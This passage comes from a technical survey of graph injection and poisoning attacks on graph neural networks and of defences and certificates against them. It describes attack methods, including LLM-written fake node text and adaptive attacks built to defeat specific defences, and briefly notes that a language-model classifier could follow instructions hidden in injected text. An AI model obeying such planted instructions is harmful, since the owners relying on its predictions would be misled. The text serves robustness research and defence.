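PEA needs a fairly large budget, and at 10% it does only slightly better than random weights. Most of the damage seems to come from the weighted links themselves. With 27 fake nodes, the squared weights can add up to about 132, the number of ordinary links those nodes would have. Those ordinary links would have a total weight of 132, but spreading the same budget evenly over all 73,116 possible links gives a total of about 3,100, even though each link has a weight of only 0.04.

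A citation either exists or doesn't, so the owner of a citation graph could reject fractional weights. *PEANUT* recommends checking inputs for this reason. Fractional weights are normal in some graphs, though, such as road networks weighted by distance. *PEANUT* also describes a version of PEA with ordinary links, but tests that version only on predicting properties of molecules.

Checking node features also limits the damage. When the fake nodes had features copied from genuine ones, PEA lowered the linear GCN's accuracy by 45.7 points at a 5% budget. A filter that removed links between nodes with dissimilar features reduced this drop to 0.4 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 3.4 points.

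### What do the queries cost?

| Attack | What it needs from the target model | Training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NIA | Nothing, if the attacker has a surrogate | Surrogate and generator | 0.0025 seconds per target after training |
| G2A2C | Scores after each new link | Three networks, through queries | No query count |
| TIRBA | Scores after each new link | Actor and critic networks, through queries | No query count |
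| PEA | Outputs for every node, once | None | One query |

The missing query counts matter because learning by trial and error can take many attempts. If G2A2C trained on 1,000 targets 50 times each, with one link per attempt, it would need at least 50,000 queries. *PEANUT* repeated its tests of G2A2C only three or five times because the attack was slow, compared with ten times for the other attacks.

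How hard it is to query the model also depends on the site. Some owners might let users submit a whole graph for scoring. On a social network, the attacker would have to create a real account for every attempt, persuade someone to link to it and find out how the model's prediction changed. The network's owner would almost certainly notice fifty thousand attempts. PEA avoids repeated attempts because it needs only one query, on the unaltered graph, but few sites would show an outsider the model's output for every member.

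### Features that somebody has to write

On many sites the attacker submits text, and the owner converts it into features. Lei and colleagues found that optimised features lost most of their effect when converted to text. One of their attacks, WTGIA, avoids this by choosing words from the start:

1. Represent each paper by 500 features, each recording whether a common word appears.
2. Use a surrogate's gradients to pick the most harmful words, up to a limit.
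3. Have a language model write a passage that contains these words. With an open model, the attacker can also block the rest of the 500 words.
4. Ask for corrections if words are missing, and keep the version that uses the most.

Suppose a defence deletes links with a cosine similarity of $c$ or less. If the target has $k$ of the 500 words, the fake has $m$, and they share $a$, the link survives only if

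$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{mk}} > c.$$

If a target node has 20 words, a fake node has 15 and the similarity threshold is 0.1, the number of shared words $a$ must be more than 1.73. The similarity check is therefore easy to pass, because two shared words are enough and the fake node's other 13 can come from rival classes.

The need for readable text limits the attacker more. When Lei and colleagues increased the number of words the language model had to include, it left out a larger share of them. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked best with about 50 words. Telling the model to stay on the dataset's topics weakened the attack. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and current models could probably fit in more words.

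The attacker also has to guess how the owner will convert the text. WTGIA reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48% when the owner used the same 500 words. When the owner used a neural text encoder instead, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to about 78%.

Lyu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows even less. Their attack, ATAG-LLM, makes no queries and uses the labels of a few nodes outside the target model's training set. It trains a small surrogate model to find the target node's most important neighbours. A language model (GPT-4o mini) then writes several texts on the dataset's topic, and the attack keeps the one least similar to the target node and these neighbours.

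The table shows the success rate in per cent with five fake nodes, each with one link. The graphs contain history books and fitness products sold on Amazon. EGNNGuard is the faster version of GNNGuard.

| | Books, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA (no text) | 40.4 | 16.7 | 39.0 | 5.1 |
| WTGIA | 16.6 | 14.4 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Random text on the topic | 25.6 | 29.0 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
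| ATAG-LLM | 25.1 | 33.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 |

ATAG-LLM was far better than random text on the fitness graph, but no better against the GCN on the books graph. Lyu and colleagues suggest that random text can differ more from the target's meaning on the books graph because the book descriptions are longer.

ATAG-LLM also beat TDGIA on the fitness graph, although TDGIA can choose any features. TDGIA probably did badly because it relies heavily on its surrogate, which had few labels to learn from. Having to write text can't itself have helped ATAG-LLM, because an attacker who can choose any features could inject the same ones that the text produces.

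### Poisoning GNNs that use language-model features

Some newer GNNs use a language model to convert each node's text into features. In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) tested attacks that poison such models through either the text or the links. Changing only the text usually reduced accuracy by less than 5%. An attacker changing links at random had to change more than 10% of them to do similar damage.

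Their own attack, GraphTextack, injects nodes and chooses text and links together. The attacker can query the model's predictions but has no surrogate. An evolutionary search works on one injection at a time:

1. Create a population of candidates, each with a set of links and a strategy for generating features. The number of links follows the distribution in the genuine graph.
2. Score each candidate by how much it lowers the model's confidence and how influential its position in the graph is.
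3. Keep the best candidates, combine their links and feature strategies, and change some at random.
4. Repeat for several generations, then inject the best candidate and start on the next.

Ma and colleagues report that GraphTextack did more damage than 12 other attacks in tests on five graphs and two models. Adding 100 fake nodes, with 20 candidates and 10 generations for each, would still take up to 20,000 queries, though the attacker can store results to avoid repeating any.

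GraphTextack's search queries a trained model, but its fake nodes are supposed to enter the graph before training. This makes sense if the owner retrains regularly, because the attacker can query the current model to prepare an attack on the next one. The search doesn't retrain the model for each candidate, so GraphTextack, like AFGSM, depends on the damage persisting after the owner retrains.

### When a language model makes the prediction

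An owner can also replace the GNN with a language model that classifies each node from its text, with or without the text of some neighbours. The fake node then no longer has a fixed weight in a sum. It can affect a classification only if its text is in the prompt, and even then the model can ignore it if it seems irrelevant.

Lei and colleagues tested this with the fake texts from WTGIA. The table shows the language model's accuracy in per cent when its prompt contained no labelled examples.

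| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours included, no attack | 78.6 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
| Neighbours included, WTGIA | 74.8 | 67.7 | 89.3 |
| Neighbours left out | 67.9 | 59.5 | 89.8 |

The attack lowered performance by at most 3.8 points. On PubMed, including the neighbours did not improve performance, so the owner could leave them out and be immune to injection without losing any. On Cora and Citeseer, including the neighbours was still better under attack. If a stronger attack changed that, the owner could switch to the target's text alone, which limits how much an attacker can gain.

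This was an easy test for the defender, because WTGIA's words were chosen to fool a GCN. An attacker who knew that a language model would read the text could write it to mislead the model, or hide instructions in it. Ma and colleagues mention such prompt injection as a known weakness of language models. A GCN that counts words can't follow instructions, so a defender who replaces it with a language model blocks one kind of attack but becomes vulnerable to another.

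### The price of each restriction

The fairest way to measure the effect of a restriction is to compare the same kind of attack with and without it in a single study. The table gives misclassification rates in per cent. Its rows use different models and budgets, so readers can't compare them to determine which restriction weakens an attack most.

| Restriction | Test | No attack | Unrestricted | Restricted |
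|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surrogate GCN instead of the target model | G-NIA against APPNP, Citeseer | 19.9 | 41.5 | 28.9 |
| Text recovered from optimised features, often unreadable | Best attack on a GCN, Cora | 12.8 | 68.9 | 34.2 |
| Readable text from a simple prompt | Best attack on a GCN, Cora | 12.8 | 68.9 | 19.2 |

The loss from using a surrogate also depends on the graph. With a surrogate, G-NIA lost more than half of its effect on Citeseer, but it still made APPNP misclassify over 99% of targets on Reddit and the product graph. Both graphs have continuous features, which the attacker could set to any value in the genuine range. But those features come from text, and the near-perfect success rates for a single fake node don't account for a real attacker having to write a post or product description that produces the right values.

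## Which defences hold up, and what can be proved?

The owner of a GNN can defend it by filtering the graph, changing the model's architecture or training the model against simulated attacks. These defences require different amounts of computation at different times.

| What the owner does | Useful against | Added training | Added work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters the graph | Evasion if done before each prediction, poisoning if done before training | None for a model already in use | One filtering pass |
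| Changes the architecture | Both | One ordinary run, somewhat slower | The same extra operations |
| Trains against simulated attacks | Mainly evasion | About 11 times as much with ten attack steps per update | None |

The Jaccard filter needs little computation because it only compares linked nodes. *KCES*, a 2025 defence, also avoids extra training. Some other defences need much more computation and memory. For example, GRB's version of GNNGuard compares every pair of nodes, which means 435 billion pairs on the KDD Cup graph. Storing one four-byte number for each pair would take about 1.7 terabytes.

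Adversarial training is suited to defending against evasion attacks because it starts from a clean training graph. If the graph is already poisoned, the owner adds simulated fake nodes to the attacker's, and the model learns from both.

### Layer normalisation

Zheng and colleagues apply layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector, to the raw features and again after every graph layer except the last.

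In the earlier example of similarity pruning, a fake neighbour with features (−5, 5) outweighed a target with (4, 3) and its genuine neighbour with (4, 1). Normalisation turns both genuine vectors into (1, −1) and the fake into (−1, 1). The totals are now 1 and −1, and the first is larger, so the prediction stays at class A. Two fakes would produce a tie, and three would flip the prediction.

Normalisation therefore stops attackers from gaining influence through very large feature values, but they can still inject many nodes or choose the direction of the feature vectors. It adds only 860 parameters to the 28,167 in GRB's GCN for Cora. RobustGCN, which represents each node by a mean and a variance and gives less weight to features with high variance, has twice as many parameters as the GCN.

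### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the owner looks for parameters that work well even on the worst graph an attacker could build:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{j \in L} \ell\big(M_\theta(G')_j,\, y_j\big).$$

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly on a large graph, so the owner approximates it with a short attack. Zheng and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Train the model normally for a few iterations.
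2. Inject fake nodes and adjust their features with FGSM, so that the current model makes more mistakes on the training nodes.
3. Update the model's weights to reduce its loss on the genuine training nodes in the attacked graph.
4. Discard the fakes, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops falling.

The attack takes ten steps before each update. Each step runs the model forwards to compute the loss and backwards to find how the features should change, which is about as much work as an ordinary training update. One update therefore takes 11 passes instead of one, and 200 updates take 2,200 passes. The steps can't run in parallel, because each starts from the features the previous one produced. The owner also can't reuse an old attack, since fakes that worked against the last version may not work against the new one.

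Adversarial training can take more computation for other models. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) covers models that use attention and need extra features describing each node's position in the graph. Its adversarial training needs at least $2B$ times as many model evaluations as normal training, where $B$ is the number of graphs in a batch, so a batch of 32 graphs needs at least 64 times as many. Injection attacks are hard to run on several graphs at once, and the owner has to recompute the position features after each change.

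The attack that Zheng and colleagues simulate during training is weak. Its ten FGSM steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.1, on Cora within a range of about −0.94 to 0.94. The attacks in their tests take at least 1,000 steps. Some of the benefit may come from training with unusual extra neighbours, whether or not they are adversarial. Training with random fake nodes would test this and would avoid the ten attack steps.

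### What GRB measured in 2021

The table shows accuracy in per cent on all of GRB's target nodes, first without an attack and then under whichever of five injection attacks did the most damage.

| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | KDD Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, adversarial training | 85.6 → 84.6 | 73.9 → 73.8 | 67.9 → 67.7 |
| RobustGCN, adversarial training | 86.1 → 84.4 | 75.0 → 71.3 | 65.8 → 63.6 |
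| RobustGCN | 84.8 → 74.6 | 73.2 → 54.9 | 65.9 → 62.0 |
| SGC, layer normalisation | 85.2 → 75.7 | 75.4 → 53.6 | 66.7 → 62.2 |
| GAT, GNNGuard | 65.7 → 65.7 | 67.1 → 67.1 | – |

Adversarial training was the most effective defence, at least with the right model. A GAT trained this way lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. On the KDD Cup graph, attacks reduced the accuracy of an undefended GAT from 68.0% to 56.6%, and that of a GAT with layer normalisation from 68.5% to 59.7%.

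The benefit depends heavily on the model, though. The accuracy of GIN, another common GNN, fell from 67.8% to 44.7% on Citeseer even with adversarial training. With layer normalisation instead, it fell from 66.0% to 52.2%.

GNNGuard's results in GRB look perfect only if one ignores its low starting accuracy. On Cora, before any attack, it was about 20 points less accurate than the other defences and not much better than the network that ignored links in Chen and colleagues' tests. GRB's GNNGuard may therefore have been deleting most of the useful links along with the fake ones. Chen and colleagues' pruning defences lost far less accuracy on the clean graph, which suggests that the problem is GRB's settings rather than pruning itself.

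The defenders using adversarial training also knew roughly what attacks to expect. On Cora, they trained their models against 20 fake nodes with 20 links each and features in exactly the range that the attackers could use. The attacks in the table used 60 fake nodes but had the same limits on links and features. GRB's results don't show how well the defence works when the owner badly misjudges the attacker's budget.

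### Newer tests

An attacker allowed to add more nodes and links can defeat defences that looked strong in GRB. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) presents RUNG, which changes how a node combines its neighbours' features. The paper's tests on Citeseer allowed 100 fake nodes with up to 200 links each, so fake links could outnumber genuine ones by more than four to one.

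| Model | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.4 | 28.1 |
| GNNGuard | 73.5 | 34.7 |
| SoftMedian | 74.8 | 38.9 |
| RUNG | 75.7 | 51.1 |

SoftMedian replaces the usual weighted average with something close to a median. Suppose a target and its two neighbours have values of 1, 1 and 0.5, and the sign of the result gives the class. One fake neighbour with a value of −3 makes the average negative, but making the median negative takes three, however extreme their values. A median offers little protection against an attacker with 20,000 links, who can give nearly every node more fake neighbours than genuine ones.

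*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested smaller attacks with the harmonious objective (HAO), which makes fake nodes resemble their neighbours. With 50 fake nodes of up to five links each on Cora-ML, RobustGCN scored 76.3% and GNNGuard 74.5%, no better than an undefended GCN at 76.4%. The paper's own defence scored 80.8%. It randomly deletes nodes and links from each of many copies of the graph, then takes a vote among the resulting predictions.

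### Attacks designed against one defence

A defence can look strong because nobody has tried to break it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences and chose seven, mostly the best-known of each type, before running any experiments. They then designed what they call an adaptive attack against each one, using full knowledge of the model, its parameters and its defence. Researchers usually plan the attack on an ordinary GCN instead, then reuse the same graph changes against the defended model.

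Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness by 40% on average. For attacks on a whole graph, the main robustness score is the area between two lines on a chart of accuracy against attack budget: the model's accuracy under attack, and the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The 40% is therefore not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN whose settings had also been tuned.

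The worst failure was SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified version built from its main patterns. Ordinary attacks use up their allowed changes on links that this step removes. The step also makes gradients unstable, so an attacker can't easily tell which links would survive. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation while planning the attack, then tested the result on the real defence. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. They needed about three days to build a first working attack on SVD-GCN, and half an hour to build one on the Jaccard defence.

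ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph during training, was harder to poison. At first the attack worked only if the owner retrained with the same random seed. Planning the attack against several models trained with different seeds removed this limitation.

All these attacks change links between existing nodes, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over to injection. Deleting genuine links was especially effective against GNNGuard and SoftMedian. An injection attacker can't do that, but it can choose the features of the nodes it adds. HAO, which made TDGIA much more damaging to pruning defences, is close to an adaptive injection attack on them.

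Mujkanovic and colleagues also left out adversarial training, the best defence in GRB. Combined with layer normalisation, it held up fairly well against HAO on Cora, but HAO targets defences that check similarity. In a fair test, the attacker would plan the injection on the trained model itself, with more steps and a different budget than in training.

*GPromptShield* (2026) traces the general problem to defences that rely on a single sign of attack, such as low similarity, which an attacker can learn to avoid. It describes training a detector on generated attacks instead, without choosing a sign in advance. Such a detector may generalise better, but an attacker with a copy of it can still search for fake nodes that it misses.

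### How random deletion gives a guarantee

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) points out that most defences are heuristic and offer no guarantee of the model's robustness. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no injection within a stated budget can change a particular prediction, whatever features the fake nodes have.

The voting defence by Lai, Zhu and colleagues can provide such a proof. For each vote, it deletes all of a node's links with probability $p_n$ and each individual link with probability $p_e$, and a base model then classifies the target. The defence outputs the class with the most votes. The proof works because the deletions often cut off all the fake nodes.

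Suppose $p_n = 0.9$, $p_e = 0.5$, and the attacker adds ten fake nodes with five links each.

- The deletions remove a given fake node 90% of the time.
- If the fake node survives, one of its links survives only if the link and the node at its other end both do. The chance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so all five links disappear with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$.
- The total chance of cutting off one fake is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.774 ≈ 0.977, and the chance of cutting off all ten is about 0.795.

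For $\rho$ fake nodes with $\tau$ links each, the formula is

$$\tilde p = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

If the same random deletions are applied to the clean graph and the attacked one, no fake link survives in 79.5% of cases, and the base model casts the same vote on both. In the worst case, every vote in the other 20.5% moves from the leading class to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by at most 2 × 0.205 = 0.41. A target with a 75–25 vote has a lead of 0.50, so no attack within this budget can change its class. A target with a 65–35 vote has a lead of only 0.30, so it has no guarantee, although a real attack might still fail.

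If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes on the clean graph, the condition is

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \tilde p).$$

The lead is at most 1, so the certificate requires $\tilde p$ to be above one half. With the probabilities in this example, it can cover at most 30 fake nodes. Deleting only links would not work here, because all 50 fake links would have to be deleted independently, and the chance of that is only about 0.5% even with $p_e = 0.9$.

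Lai, Zhu and colleagues use a looser condition, $p_A - p_B > 1/\tilde p - 1$, which requires a lead of only 0.26 here. It assumes that votes split the same way when all the fake nodes are cut off as they do overall. But a fake node's link is more likely to disappear when the genuine node at its other end has been deleted, and that deletion can also affect the vote.

A counterexample shows how this can fail. Let $p_n = 0.3$ and $p_e = 0.5$, and suppose the target is well connected. The base model predicts A if the target still has genuine neighbours and no fake one, and B otherwise. On the clean graph, A gets about 70% of the predictions and B about 30%, a lead of about 0.4. For an attack with one fake node and one link, $\tilde p$ is 0.755, so the looser condition requires a lead of only 0.32 and certifies the target. But if the fake node links to the target, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.65,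 or about 46%, and B wins. The stricter condition requires a lead of 0.49, so it correctly does not certify the target.

Real GNNs may rarely behave like this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any base model. The certified accuracies that Lai, Zhu and colleagues report may therefore be somewhat too high.

### One model or a thousand

For evasion, the owner trains one model on randomly thinned graphs so that it can handle missing links. Lai, Zhu and colleagues then collect 100,000 votes from it to estimate the vote shares, so all the extra computation happens during prediction.

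In a poisoning attack, the fake nodes could also affect the base model's weights. The random deletions therefore have to come before training, and every vote needs its own trained model. Lai, Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of votes to 1,000 for this reason. If each model takes ten seconds to train, training all 1,000 takes nearly three hours. With fewer votes, the estimates are less precise, and the method has to abstain on more nodes.

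The table shows accuracy in per cent when each fake node has up to five links. A certified prediction counts only if it is correct. The poisoning rows use a single setting, $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.1$, and exclude votes in which the target has lost all its links.

| | Undefended GCN, no attack | Voting, no attack | Certified for 10 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, evasion | 81.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
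| Citeseer, evasion | 70.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 |
| Cora-ML, poisoning | 81.6 | 78.4 | 53.3 |
| Citeseer, poisoning | 70.0 | 71.4 | 40.8 |

The evasion certificate lowers ordinary accuracy on Cora-ML by about eight points, but it certifies almost all the remaining correct predictions. The figures barely change between three and ten fake nodes, so the stricter condition would probably not lower them much. In the poisoning setting, voting lowers accuracy less, perhaps because it combines many different models, but its guarantee is much weaker. Its certified accuracy on Cora-ML drops to 42.9% with 20 fake nodes and 2.1% with 50.

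A defence can also work well against an attack in practice without certifying any predictions against it. The version that scored 80.8% against HAO used $p_n = 0.7$ and $p_e = 0.1$. With those values, $\tilde p$ falls below one half at three fake nodes, so the method can't certify any prediction against the 50 that the attacker injected. Deleting more of the graph would strengthen the guarantee but leave the model with less information.

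### Certifying many targets together

The certificates above are calculated for each target separately, as if the attacker aimed every fake node at it. An attacker who wants to change many predictions has to divide the fake nodes among the targets. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this constraint to certify more nodes against evasion.

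Suppose an attacker adds three fake nodes with four links each, and changing the prediction for any of 100 target nodes takes at least two direct links. The attacker could put enough links on any one target to change its prediction, so certifying each target separately covers none of the 100. But 12 links can change at most six targets in a single attack, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least 94 are safe, without identifying which ones.

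The real calculation must also count paths through other nodes. Finding the best attack exactly is too slow, so Lai, Pan and colleagues let the attacker use fractions of links. This turns the task into a linear programme, which they can solve in about a minute for 140 fake nodes. This attacker is stronger than a real one, so the guarantee remains valid but may cover fewer nodes than an exact calculation would.

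The table shows the percentage of targets certified. The targets are 100 nodes that the model classified correctly. Each fake node has at most six links on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

| Fake nodes | Cora-ML, separate | Cora-ML, collective | Citeseer, separate | Citeseer, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 97.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 0 | 86.2 |
| 140 | 0 | 86.2 | 0 | 81.2 |

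The separate certificates all fail at once when $\tilde p$ falls below one half. On Cora-ML, with both deletion probabilities at 0.9, this happens just after 118 fakes according to the formula, and the certified share drops from 100% at 100 fakes to zero at 120. With collective certificates, the share declines gradually but is slightly lower at small budgets because of the fractional links. An owner can compute both kinds from the same votes.

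These guarantees depend heavily on the limit on links per fake node. With the same deletion probabilities and 100 links per fake node, as in KDD Cup 2020, a separate certificate could cover at most ten fake nodes, whereas the contest allowed 500.

### Certificates for training data

A defender can certify against poisoning with fewer models by dividing the training data into groups and training one model on each. Suppose 50 models vote, 35 for class A and 15 for class B. If each fake node can affect only one group, it can change only one vote and shrink the lead of 20 by at most two. Nine fakes therefore can't change the result, and this guarantee is certain rather than statistical.

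Links in a graph make this harder because they can carry a fake node's influence from one group to another. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) addresses this with PGNNCert, which has one version that divides the graph by nodes and another that divides it by links. The node version certified more predictions against injection than either poisoning defence by Lai, Zhu and colleagues, and it puts no limit on the number of links per fake node. The link version did worse than the better of those two defences.

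In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) derive certificates without voting. They use a mathematical description of how very wide networks train to combine training and attack into one optimisation problem. Their certificates cover changes to the features of existing nodes, not injection. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends certification to labels and links. Labels matter for injection too, because attackers like NIPA choose the labels of their fake nodes.

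*AuditVotes* (2025), which tries to make certified defences more accurate, keeps all test nodes out of the training graph, because certificates would also be meaningless if the model had memorised the clean graph.

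## What does retraining cost, and does it change the result?

Poisoning tests need far more training runs than evasion tests, because each attack produces a different graph that needs its own training run. The largest measurements of how retraining changes the result come from attacks that modify links. These attacks usually caused more errors after retraining, but some of the extra errors probably came from random variation between training runs.

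### Counting the training runs

Suppose a benchmark scores $A$ untargeted attacks on $D$ defences. To test evasion, the organisers train each defence once on the clean graph and run it on every attacked graph, which takes $D$ trainings and $AD$ sets of predictions. To test poisoning, they train each defence once on the clean graph to measure its accuracy without an attack, then again on every attacked graph, which takes $D + AD$ trainings. The table uses the 28 attacks and 12 defences from the KDD Cup comparison by Zou and colleagues.

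| | Trainings | 28 attacks, 12 defences | With ten random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | $D$ | 12 | 120 |
| Poisoning | $D + AD$ | 348 | 3,480 |

If each training run takes an hour, the evasion test takes half a day and the poisoning test takes two weeks. Running the poisoning test with ten seeds takes nearly five months. Defences that use adversarial training increase these times, because each of their training runs can take about 11 times as long.

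Fixed models also make a benchmark easier to extend. Testing a new attack requires no training under evasion, but 12 training runs under poisoning. With fixed models, the organisers need only the trained weights, which the KDD Cup teams submitted. To retrain the defences, they would also need every team's training code.

Targeted attacks take more computation to test, because the attacker produces a separate graph for each target. With 50 targets, the 336 retrainings become 16,800.

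### Why fixed models make comparisons cleaner

Two training runs on the same graph usually produce different weights because they start from different random numbers. If the model is fixed, every attack is tested on the same weights, so any difference between two attacks' scores comes from the attacks. If the model is retrained, each score also depends on random variation in that training run.

Suppose random variation in training changes a defence's accuracy with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the organisers retrain $n$ times for each attack, the measured difference between two attacks has a standard deviation of

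$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

If results vary between retrainings with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ points, and each attack is measured with one retraining, the difference between two attacks has a standard error of about 0.7 points. An attack that is truly half a point stronger would then appear weaker about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 50 retrainings per attack for every defence.

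A fixed model also has quirks that one attack may happen to exploit. Testing on several fixed copies of each defence reduces this problem, and every attack can use the same copies.

### A benchmark that tested both settings

Ngo and colleagues tested six published attacks and a simple one of their own in both settings, on six graphs. They attacked four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones. They excluded adversarial training from the defences because it needs a clean graph.

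All the attacks change existing graphs without adding nodes, and the main tests allow one to five link changes per target. The simple attack, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate model. It either links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample or removes the target's link to an influential neighbour.

On all but the largest graph, Ngo and colleagues divided the nodes into training, validation and test sets in five different ways. They trained each victim three times per split and attacked 50 targets each time. The evasion test therefore needs 15 models, which can serve for every attack and budget. The poisoning test retrains for every target, which takes

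$$5 \times 3 \times 50 = 750$$

retrainings for each combination of attack, victim, graph and budget. With seven attacks and five budgets, that is 26,250 retrainings per victim on each graph.

Ngo and colleagues report 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were for choosing the models' settings and 98,960 for the attacks. The 354,501 figure mistakenly counts the 14,151 configurations as extra runs.

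A bigger problem is that the total for the attacks counts only 15 runs per result, even for poisoning. The main results cover 58 pairs of victim and graph, excluding ogbn-arxiv. Under the published procedure, these would need 870 models for evasion and about 1.5 million retrainings for poisoning. Either the total omits nearly all the retraining, or the experiments did not follow that procedure.

### Where the time goes

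The time needed for 750 retrainings depends heavily on the defence. The table multiplies the average training times that Ngo and colleagues report for PubMed by 750. The totals are for one attack at one budget, assuming the runs take place one after another.

| Defence | One training | 15 models | 750 retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 4 seconds | 1 minute | 55 minutes |
| GRAND | 93 seconds | 23 minutes | 19 hours |
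| RUNG | 71 minutes | 18 hours | 37 days |
| GCORN | 77 minutes | 19 hours | 40 days |

Ngo and colleagues stopped any job that took more than 120 hours on a single split. One split needs 150 retrainings, which would take about 178 hours for RUNG and 192 for GCORN, so neither defence has results on PubMed.

RUNG and GCORN are also missing evasion results. For RUNG, the likely reason is that trying all 216 of its configurations would alone have taken more than 120 hours. GCORN had only 27 configurations, which would take about 35 hours, and the three models for an evasion test would take less than four. The procedure tests evasion and poisoning in the same loop, so the slow poisoning test may have prevented a much faster evasion test of GCORN.

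On ogbn-arxiv, only three attacks and two victim models, GCN and GraphSAGE, finished within the limit, and the attack itself was often the obstacle. The table shows the time in seconds to make one change for one target. The attacker can train the surrogate once and reuse it, but has to repeat the other two stages for every target.

| Attack | Training the surrogate | Preparation | Choosing the change |
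|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 12.5 | 362 | 894 |
| GOttack | 12.8 | 326 | 289 |
| PR-BCD | 7.9 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
| SGA | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| L¹D-RND | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

At these speeds, Nettack needs more than 17 hours for 50 targets, while SGA needs about 30 seconds. SGA is faster because it searches only a small area around the target, whereas Nettack compares possible changes across the whole graph. The other two attacks, FGA and PGD, ran out of memory because they store a value for every pair of nodes. With 169,343 nodes and four bytes per value, they need about 115 gigabytes, and the GPUs had 44.

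An evasion-only benchmark would have had the same trouble with these attacks, because planning them takes computation even when the victim model isn't retrained.

### How the error rates changed

Nettack caused more errors on two of the three homophilic graphs after retraining. The table shows the misclassification rate under Nettack, in per cent, with one change per target, averaged over the four undefended GNNs.

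| | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7 | 32.6 |
| Citeseer | 26.1 | 34.8 |
| PubMed | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Reported average | 27.8 | 32.5 |

Ngo and colleagues call the rise in the average a relative increase of 4.72%, but it is 4.72 percentage points.

On ogbn-arxiv, retraining made very little difference. SGA's average misclassification rate against a GCN was identical with and without retraining at every budget, rising from 36.7% with one change to 58.7% with five. Across all three attacks and both victims, the two results never differed by more than four points. One altered link among more than a million probably has little effect on the trained weights, so the retrained model behaves much like the old one.

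For defended models, the paper's text doesn't match its detailed results. Ngo and colleagues write that defences reduced Nettack's average rate on homophilic graphs to 32.2% under evasion and 23.56% under poisoning, and conclude that poisoning is generally easier to defend against. But averaging their detailed results for one change gives about 20% under evasion, where the model is fixed, and 23% under poisoning, where it is retrained. The rate is therefore higher under poisoning, as it is for undefended models, but the gap is smaller.

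The results for all seven attacks combined also contradict that conclusion. The average rate after one change was higher with retraining in 36 of the 41 pairs of defence and graph, lower in three and the same in two. The table shows the rates for four of the defences, first for fixed models and then after retraining. ElasticGNN is designed to tolerate large differences across a few links.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
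|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 7.4 → 8.2 | 3.9 → 4.5 | 3.8 → 5.1 | 31.4 → 31.4 | 0 → 0 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 → 30.2 | 22.0 → 27.2 | 31.4 → 31.2 | 26.3 → 33.7 | 25.0 → 31.6 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 → 25.7 | 21.3 → 27.3 | 22.2 → 21.2 | 15.6 → 25.1 | 13.0 → 22.9 |
| RUNG | 18.6 → 18.8 | 18.6 → 19.0 | – | 1.7 → 13.6 | 1.3 → 12.3 |

On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every link in the graph, so changing links could not affect its predictions. Its zeros there are therefore not evidence that it is a good defence on that dataset. On Squirrel, its error rate hardly depended on the number of changes, which suggests that something other than the attack caused the errors.

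Retraining can also change which attack looks strongest. Against an undefended GCN on Citeseer, PR-BCD clearly beat Nettack when the model was fixed, by 34.5% to 28.1%. After retraining, Nettack was slightly ahead, at 36.4% to 34.3%. That lead is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that PR-BCD lost its advantage.

L¹D-RND was the most damaging attack on defended models about equally often in both settings, in 19 of 45 comparisons under evasion and 18 of 45 under poisoning. It was especially effective against GRAND. On Cora, a single L¹D-RND change made GRAND misclassify 34% of targets without retraining and 37% after retraining, compared with 13% and 19% for Nettack.

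### Errors that the attack did not cause

The way Ngo and colleagues choose targets makes poisoning look more damaging than it is. They attack only nodes that the original model classifies correctly. Without an attack, the original model's error rate on those nodes is zero by definition, but a retrained model can still get some of them wrong by chance.

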